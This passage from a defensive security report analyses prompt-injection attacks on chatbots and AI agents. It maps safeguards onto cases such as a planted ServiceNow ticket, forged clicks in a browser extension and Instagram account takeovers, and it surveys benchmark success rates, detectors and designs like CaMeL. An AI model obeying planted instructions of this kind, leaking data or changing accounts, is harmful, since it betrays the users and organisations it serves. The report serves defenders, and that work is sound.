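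This safeguard also applies regardless of who wrote the text the agent reads. David C describes a stricter rule, from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, in which a model processing someone's text has its privileges reduced to that person's. An assistant reading a stranger's email could then do only what the stranger could. The Record reports that the idea's author acknowledged it would "massively limit the capabilities of AI agents".

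Keeping the chat history on the server takes nothing away from the chatbot, but its owner has another store of conversations to protect.

Developers can label outside text as untrusted by giving it the tool role or enclosing it in tags. This takes little effort and can help the chatbot finish its work. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports that GPT-4o, an older model, completed 61 percent of its tasks under attack with no defence and 66 percent when the software marked outside text. The test came from *AgentDojo* (2024) and has 97 tasks and 629 security cases. Labelling makes the model less likely to obey a planted instruction, but the model may still obey it.

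An application can also refuse to display links or load images from unknown addresses. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), a guide for developers, suggests a looser version that lets an agent open addresses returned by a trusted source but not ones it constructed itself. These restrictions make the chatbot less useful for research, and an approved site can still leak data if it forwards visitors elsewhere.

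When ordinary code confirms actions, the model can only propose them, and the software checks each proposal and asks a verified user to approve it. People who receive many requests may stop reading them, and Meta warns about users who confirm blindly. The software must also check that a person gave the confirmation. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) describes how Anthropic's Claude extension for Chrome started built-in tasks after a click without checking whether a person had clicked. Another extension could forge the click with six lines of code and have Claude read the user's Gmail.

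Short-lived credentials need software that renews them, and a chatbot stops working if renewal fails. Credentials with narrow permissions limit what a thief can do even in the first few minutes after a theft, but each new feature needs another permission.

Database access rules barely reduce a chat app's usefulness. The developer has to test them with a second account, and features such as shared chats need exceptions that can contain mistakes.

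Deleting conversations sooner leaves less for an intruder to find, but users lose old conversations they may want, and investigators lose evidence. A court can also suspend deletion, as happened with OpenAI's API customers' data in 2025.

Logging the chatbot's full context lets an investigator find the planted text behind a strange answer, but it conflicts with deleting data quickly. David C adds that attackers usually have to refine an attack, so failed tool calls may reveal it before it succeeds. A company can compromise by keeping the logs for only a few weeks and requiring separate credentials to access them.

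### The safeguards applied to the nine cases

In the table, a safeguard "stops" an attack if it would have made the attack fail in the form it took, and "limits" an attack if it would have made the attack succeed less often, expose less or end sooner. Safeguards missing from a row were irrelevant to that attack. Some cases have two or three rows because they involved different attacks. The ratings are judgements, since nobody has repeated all these attacks with each safeguard in place.

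| Case | Attack | Would have stopped it | Would have limited it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slack AI | Secret leaked through a link | Blocking unknown addresses | Labelling; short retention |
| Company assistants | Life360's agents with service accounts | User's own permissions | Narrow credentials |
| | ServiceNow impersonation | Confirmation in code; narrow credentials | None |
| | ServiceNow planted ticket | None | Labelling; confirmation in code; narrow credentials |
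| Website plugins | Forged chat history | History on the server | Confirmation in code; context logs |
| | Planted review | Blocking unknown addresses | Labelling; context logs |
| Customer service agents | Copilot Studio replica | User's own permissions; confirmation in code | Labelling; narrow credentials; context logs |
| | Instagram takeovers | Confirmation in code | Context logs |
| Drift | Stolen tokens | None | Narrow credentials; short retention |
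| Google API keys | Map keys that opened Gemini | Narrow credentials | Short retention |
| 302.ai | Open storage bucket | Database access rules | Short retention |
| Chat databases | Chat & Ask AI | Database access rules | Short retention |
| | Lilli | Database access rules | Short retention |
| Content passed between chatbots | ChatGPT shared link | None | Short retention |
| | Gemini notifications | Confirmation in code | Labelling; blocking unknown addresses |

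The Slack AI row doesn't list the user's own permissions as a safeguard because Slack already applied them. Neither ServiceNow row lists them because both administrators, the one who was impersonated and the one whose agent read the planted ticket, really had the permissions the agent used. The stricter rule David C describes would have stopped the ticket attack by giving the agent only the ticket author's permissions. Confirmation in code would only have limited the ticket attack, since an administrator might approve the request without reading it.

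Narrow credentials are listed as stopping the ServiceNow impersonation because a separate secret for each customer would have kept out an attacker who knew only the shared one. They would not have stopped an attacker who had stolen the targeted customer's secret.

For the Copilot Studio replica, the "user" is whoever sent the email. An agent limited to that stranger's permissions couldn't have leaked customer records, but it also couldn't have done its job of forwarding requests with background from Salesforce. Blocking outside recipients in code would have interfered less with that job. The Instagram entry holds only if the code works, and Meta's own check had a bug.

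Short-lived access tokens would have done little against the Drift theft because the attackers also had refresh tokens, which can be used to get new access tokens. Tokens with narrower permissions could have let Drift create sales leads without reading support cases. For 302.ai and Lilli, "database access rules" includes the permissions on a storage bucket and on the account that a server uses to reach its database.

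The attack through ChatGPT's shared links exploited a flaw in ordinary web code, and none of the nine safeguards would have stopped it. Context logs don't stop attacks by themselves, so the table lists them only where an attack took several steps or could continue long enough for someone to intervene.

Labelling appears five times in the last column and never in the one before it, because whether it works depends on how the model reacts. Its value therefore depends on how often current models are deceived.

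### How often attacks deceive current models

The newest measurements come from *FrontierBreach*, by PromptArmor, the security company that found the Slack AI flaw in 2024. *FrontierBreach* plants attacks in long office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio and recommending trades. The attacks succeeded in 2.4 percent of test cases against Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, 7.6 percent against OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, 10.0 percent against Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and 91.4 percent against xAI's Grok 4.5. The average for the first 21 models was 34.9 percent. PromptArmor has an interest in finding attacks that work, and the margins of error are wide (4.2 points either way for Fable 5.2). Still, a company could reduce its risk considerably by using such results to choose a model.

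*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public contest in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to attack 13 models. To succeed, an attack usually had to make the agent do something harmful and leave no sign of it in the agent's final answer. Success rates ranged from 0.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers treat these results as an upper limit for single-turn attacks because contestants could read the conversation before writing their attack, which real attackers usually can't do.

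The security firm Gray Swan turned attacks from its contests into a fixed benchmark for comparing models. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that the benchmark's attacks on Claude Fable 5.1 succeeded 0.1 percent of the time with one attempt and 1.0 percent within 15. Among other companies' models, attacks succeeded within 15 attempts 9.2 percent of the time against the best model and between 24 and 53 percent against most.

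These scores change when the attacks change. In July, *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) quoted a score of 2.0 percent within 15 attempts for Claude Opus 5. By September, after Gray Swan had added new scenarios and attacks, the same model's score was 4.8 percent.

TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's model rarely failed when an attacker typed into the chat, but failed more often when the attack came through tools and outside content. A chatbot that passes tests with hostile users could therefore still follow instructions planted in a review.

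### Detectors and training

Red Hat's *Beyond guardrails* explains that small, cheap programs for detecting planted instructions can miss one hidden in a puzzle that only the main model can decode. A detector as capable as the main model could decode the puzzle, but it would slow every request and raise its cost.

Detectors can also prevent an agent from completing the user's tasks. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes a test of PromptGuard, a detector that discards any document it flags. PromptGuard blocked most attacks, but the agent it protected completed only 16.19 percent of users' tasks because the discarded documents contained information it needed. In the older GPT-4o results, a detector cut the share of completed tasks from 61 to 32 percent. *Indirect Prompt Injections* notes that some tasks in that test were impossible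 anyway because the attack had replaced the information needed to finish them.

Anthropic uses detectors called probes to flag suspicious tool results. Against the strongest automated attacker in its September report, the probes reduced the share of attempts that succeeded on Fable 5.1 from 56.87 to 12.80 percent. In a separate browser test, Anthropic combined the probes with a classifier that blocks dangerous tool calls, and no attack succeeded in 110 scenarios. Those attacks had been developed against an earlier model, so they were not adapted to this combination.

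Developers can also train a model on successful attacks, but more attacks don't always make it safer. Help Net Security reports that researchers used two automated tools to attack a small model, then trained a separate version of the model on each tool's successful attacks. One tool produced 7,132 and the other 4,282. The version trained on the larger collection obeyed up to 47.5 percent of attacks it had not seen, compared with 27.5 percent for the other version. That is a difference of only eight tasks out of 40, but the same pattern appeared in three of the researchers' four set-ups. They think many of the 7,132 attacks were the same trick in different words.

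The researchers then built PIPETTE, a system that rewards the attacking tool for finding new techniques and trains the agent to check whether each action serves the user's request. Standard attacks on the trained agent succeeded less than 0.5 percent of the time, and the agent completed slightly more ordinary tasks than before. But attackers who rewrote their text about 250 times still succeeded in up to 10 percent of the hardest cases.

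### What repeated attempts do to a low rate

Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. The probability that n attempts all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the probability of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each attempt has a 1 percent chance of success, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has about a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). An even chance takes 69 attempts. If better training reduces the chance per attempt to 0.1 percent, 100 attempts give the attacker about a 10 percent chance, but 1,000 attempts bring it back to 63 percent. A public chatbot with no message limit lets an attacker make that many attempts.

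The formula requires attempts to be independent and equally likely to succeed, but real attempts often differ. Suppose each attempt has a 2 percent chance of success against half of a company's agents and none against the other half. The average is still 1 percent, but the chance that at least one of 100 attempts on a randomly chosen agent succeeds is about 43 percent, because attempts against half the agents always fail.

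Measurements show the same effect. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports success rates of 4.7 percent for one attempt, 33.6 percent for ten and 63 percent for 100. If the attempts were independent, the rates would be 38 percent for ten and 99 percent for 100. VentureBeat reports that attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 through a graphical interface succeeded 17.8 percent of the time on the first attempt and 78.6 percent of the time within 200 attempts, whereas 200 independent attempts would almost certainly have included a success. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts failed.

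The formula can also understate an attacker's strength, because people learn from failures and their hundredth attempt may be much better than their first. In the public contest, successes rose roughly in proportion to attempts, which suggests that participants as a group didn't run out of ideas.

Suppose an attacker sends one email to 1,000 inboxes. If p is 1 percent and the results are independent, about ten assistants will obey it. But if all the assistants run the same model in the same way, they may nearly all obey it or nearly all ignore it. The average number of victims is still ten, yet the company now faces a 1 percent chance of losing almost every inbox at once. Using different models or settings in different departments could reduce that danger, though the company would have more systems to maintain.

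Limits on failed attempts reduce the number of tries an attacker gets, and monitoring can end an attack early. Neither helps much if the attacker can practise on a private copy of the same model and send only the attack that works.

### Designs that assume the model will be deceived

David C, writing for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, advises developers to concentrate on safeguards outside the model that limit what the system can do, and to treat a tool as though the attacker had direct access to it. Blocking known phrases is a poor substitute because an attacker can reword an instruction in countless ways.

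Meta's Rule of Two adapts Willison's "lethal trifecta" into a test for developers. Until models can reliably detect and refuse injections, Meta says an agent should do no more than two of these three things in one session: process untrusted input, access private data or sensitive systems, and make changes or communicate externally. An agent that needs all three should be supervised, such as through human approval or another reliable check.

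In Meta's example, an email assistant has all three properties. Its developer could let it read mail only from trusted senders, keep it away from private data, or require approval before it sends mail to anyone new. Each choice removes something users want. Meta concedes that the rule is a poor fit for background tasks, because nobody may be available to approve an action. Meta also allows an agent to change which properties it has during a session. For example, it could search the web first, then lose its outside connection before it opens internal systems.

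Meta published the rule in October 2025. It reduces the worst outcomes but doesn't prevent false answers, and when a system has all three properties, its safety depends on the check used in place of the missing restriction. The support assistant involved in the Instagram takeovers the following spring appears to have had all three, since it took requests from strangers and could change accounts. The check that should have made this safe had a bug.

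CaMeL, a 2025 design by Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich, reduces reliance on approval. It uses two models. The privileged model reads the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out, while the quarantined model reads untrusted text and has no tools.

Suppose an employee asks the chatbot to post the delivery date from a supplier's latest email in the team's Slack channel. The privileged model writes a program that fetches the email, has the quarantined model extract the date, and posts it there. An instruction in the email to forward the inbox can deceive the quarantined model, but that model can't send anything, and the program's steps are already set. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) explains that the software running the program also records where each piece of data came from and checks this against security rules before every tool call.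 If an attacker changed a recipient's address, the rules could block the message.

The paper reports that CaMeL eliminated nearly all the attacks in the AgentDojo test with comparable task performance. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) also describes much better security than labelling or filtering the available tools, for a "comparatively modest utility cost". Some chatbots would lose more utility. If an employee asks an agent to do whatever a ticket requests, the program can't be completed until a model has read the ticket. CaMeL also can't tell whether the supplier's email contains the right date.

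Splitting the work between a privileged model and a quarantined one is called the dual LLM pattern. David C also points to a 2025 paper by Beurer-Kellner and colleagues that describes different designs for different uses. An agent that reads strangers' email and can open customer records gains much more from having two models than a public help chatbot with no tools, which hardly needs them.

### Better models or better design

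The argument for better models is that they have improved quickly. In PromptArmor's test, the success rate of attacks fell from 33.3 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 7.6 percent for GPT-6 Astra, and from 22.4 percent for Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash to 2.4 percent for Gemini 4 Carbon. In July, Willison (2026) quoted Anthropic's Boris Cherny calling Opus 5 "very hard to prompt inject successfully". The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that attacks on the model failed in all 129 browser scenarios Anthropic tested in its own software.

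The strongest support for this view comes from Anthropic's September report. Anthropic's classifiers send some requests that may involve hacking to an older model, Opus 4.8, instead of Fable 5.1. In the coding test with the strongest automated attacker, every successful attack was in a request that Opus 4.8 answered. Fable 5.1 answered 2,826 requests and obeyed none of the planted instructions. Those requests may have contained easier attacks, since they had not triggered the classifiers. But the result also means that a safeguard against hacking increased exposure to prompt injection, and that a chatbot's resistance can depend on a model its owner didn't choose.

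The same report contains the best evidence against relying on the model itself to resist attacks. Gray Swan's earlier automated attacker succeeded in 2.68 percent of its attempts on Opus 5 in 40 coding scenarios. Gray Swan then trained a stronger attacker for longer and on more varied attacks, and it succeeded in 90.93 percent of attempts on the same model and scenarios. Anthropic considers this test much harsher than real conditions, because the attacker had practised on those scenarios. Even so, a low success rate applies only to the attacks that were tested, and a company can't know which attacks it will face next.

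Newer or larger models do not always resist attacks better. *INFUSE* (2026) found that attacks succeeded in 26.3 percent of runs with GPT-5 but only 8.4 percent with the smaller GPT-5-Nano. In PromptArmor's test, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro did worse than Kimi K3, at 50.0 percent compared with 31.4 percent.

Schneier thinks it is impossible to prevent prompt injection in general, but that developers are getting much better at blocking it in specific cases. A reader of his blog objected that the paper he cited concerns a different kind of attack, and that other architectures might separate trusted from untrusted text. David C says only that complete prevention may never be possible. OpenAI said in December 2025 that the problem was unlikely to disappear soon, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Steps Up Security as ChatGPT Atlas Faces Ongoing Prompt Injection Threats* (2025).

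A rule built correctly into the system blocks an action however cleverly the attacker writes. But programmers make mistakes, as the forged clicks in Claude's Chrome extension and the missing comparison at Meta show. System design also can't protect the content of an answer, which still depends on the model.

The evidence favours safeguards in code wherever a single successful attack would be unacceptable, such as one that triggers a payment, a password reset or an export of customer records. With a better model, the code has to intervene less often, and strict designs may also lose less usefulness. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* predicts this for CaMeL as models get better at planning and writing programs. Where no rule can contain the harm and the remaining risk is too high, David C advises that the task may not suit a language model.
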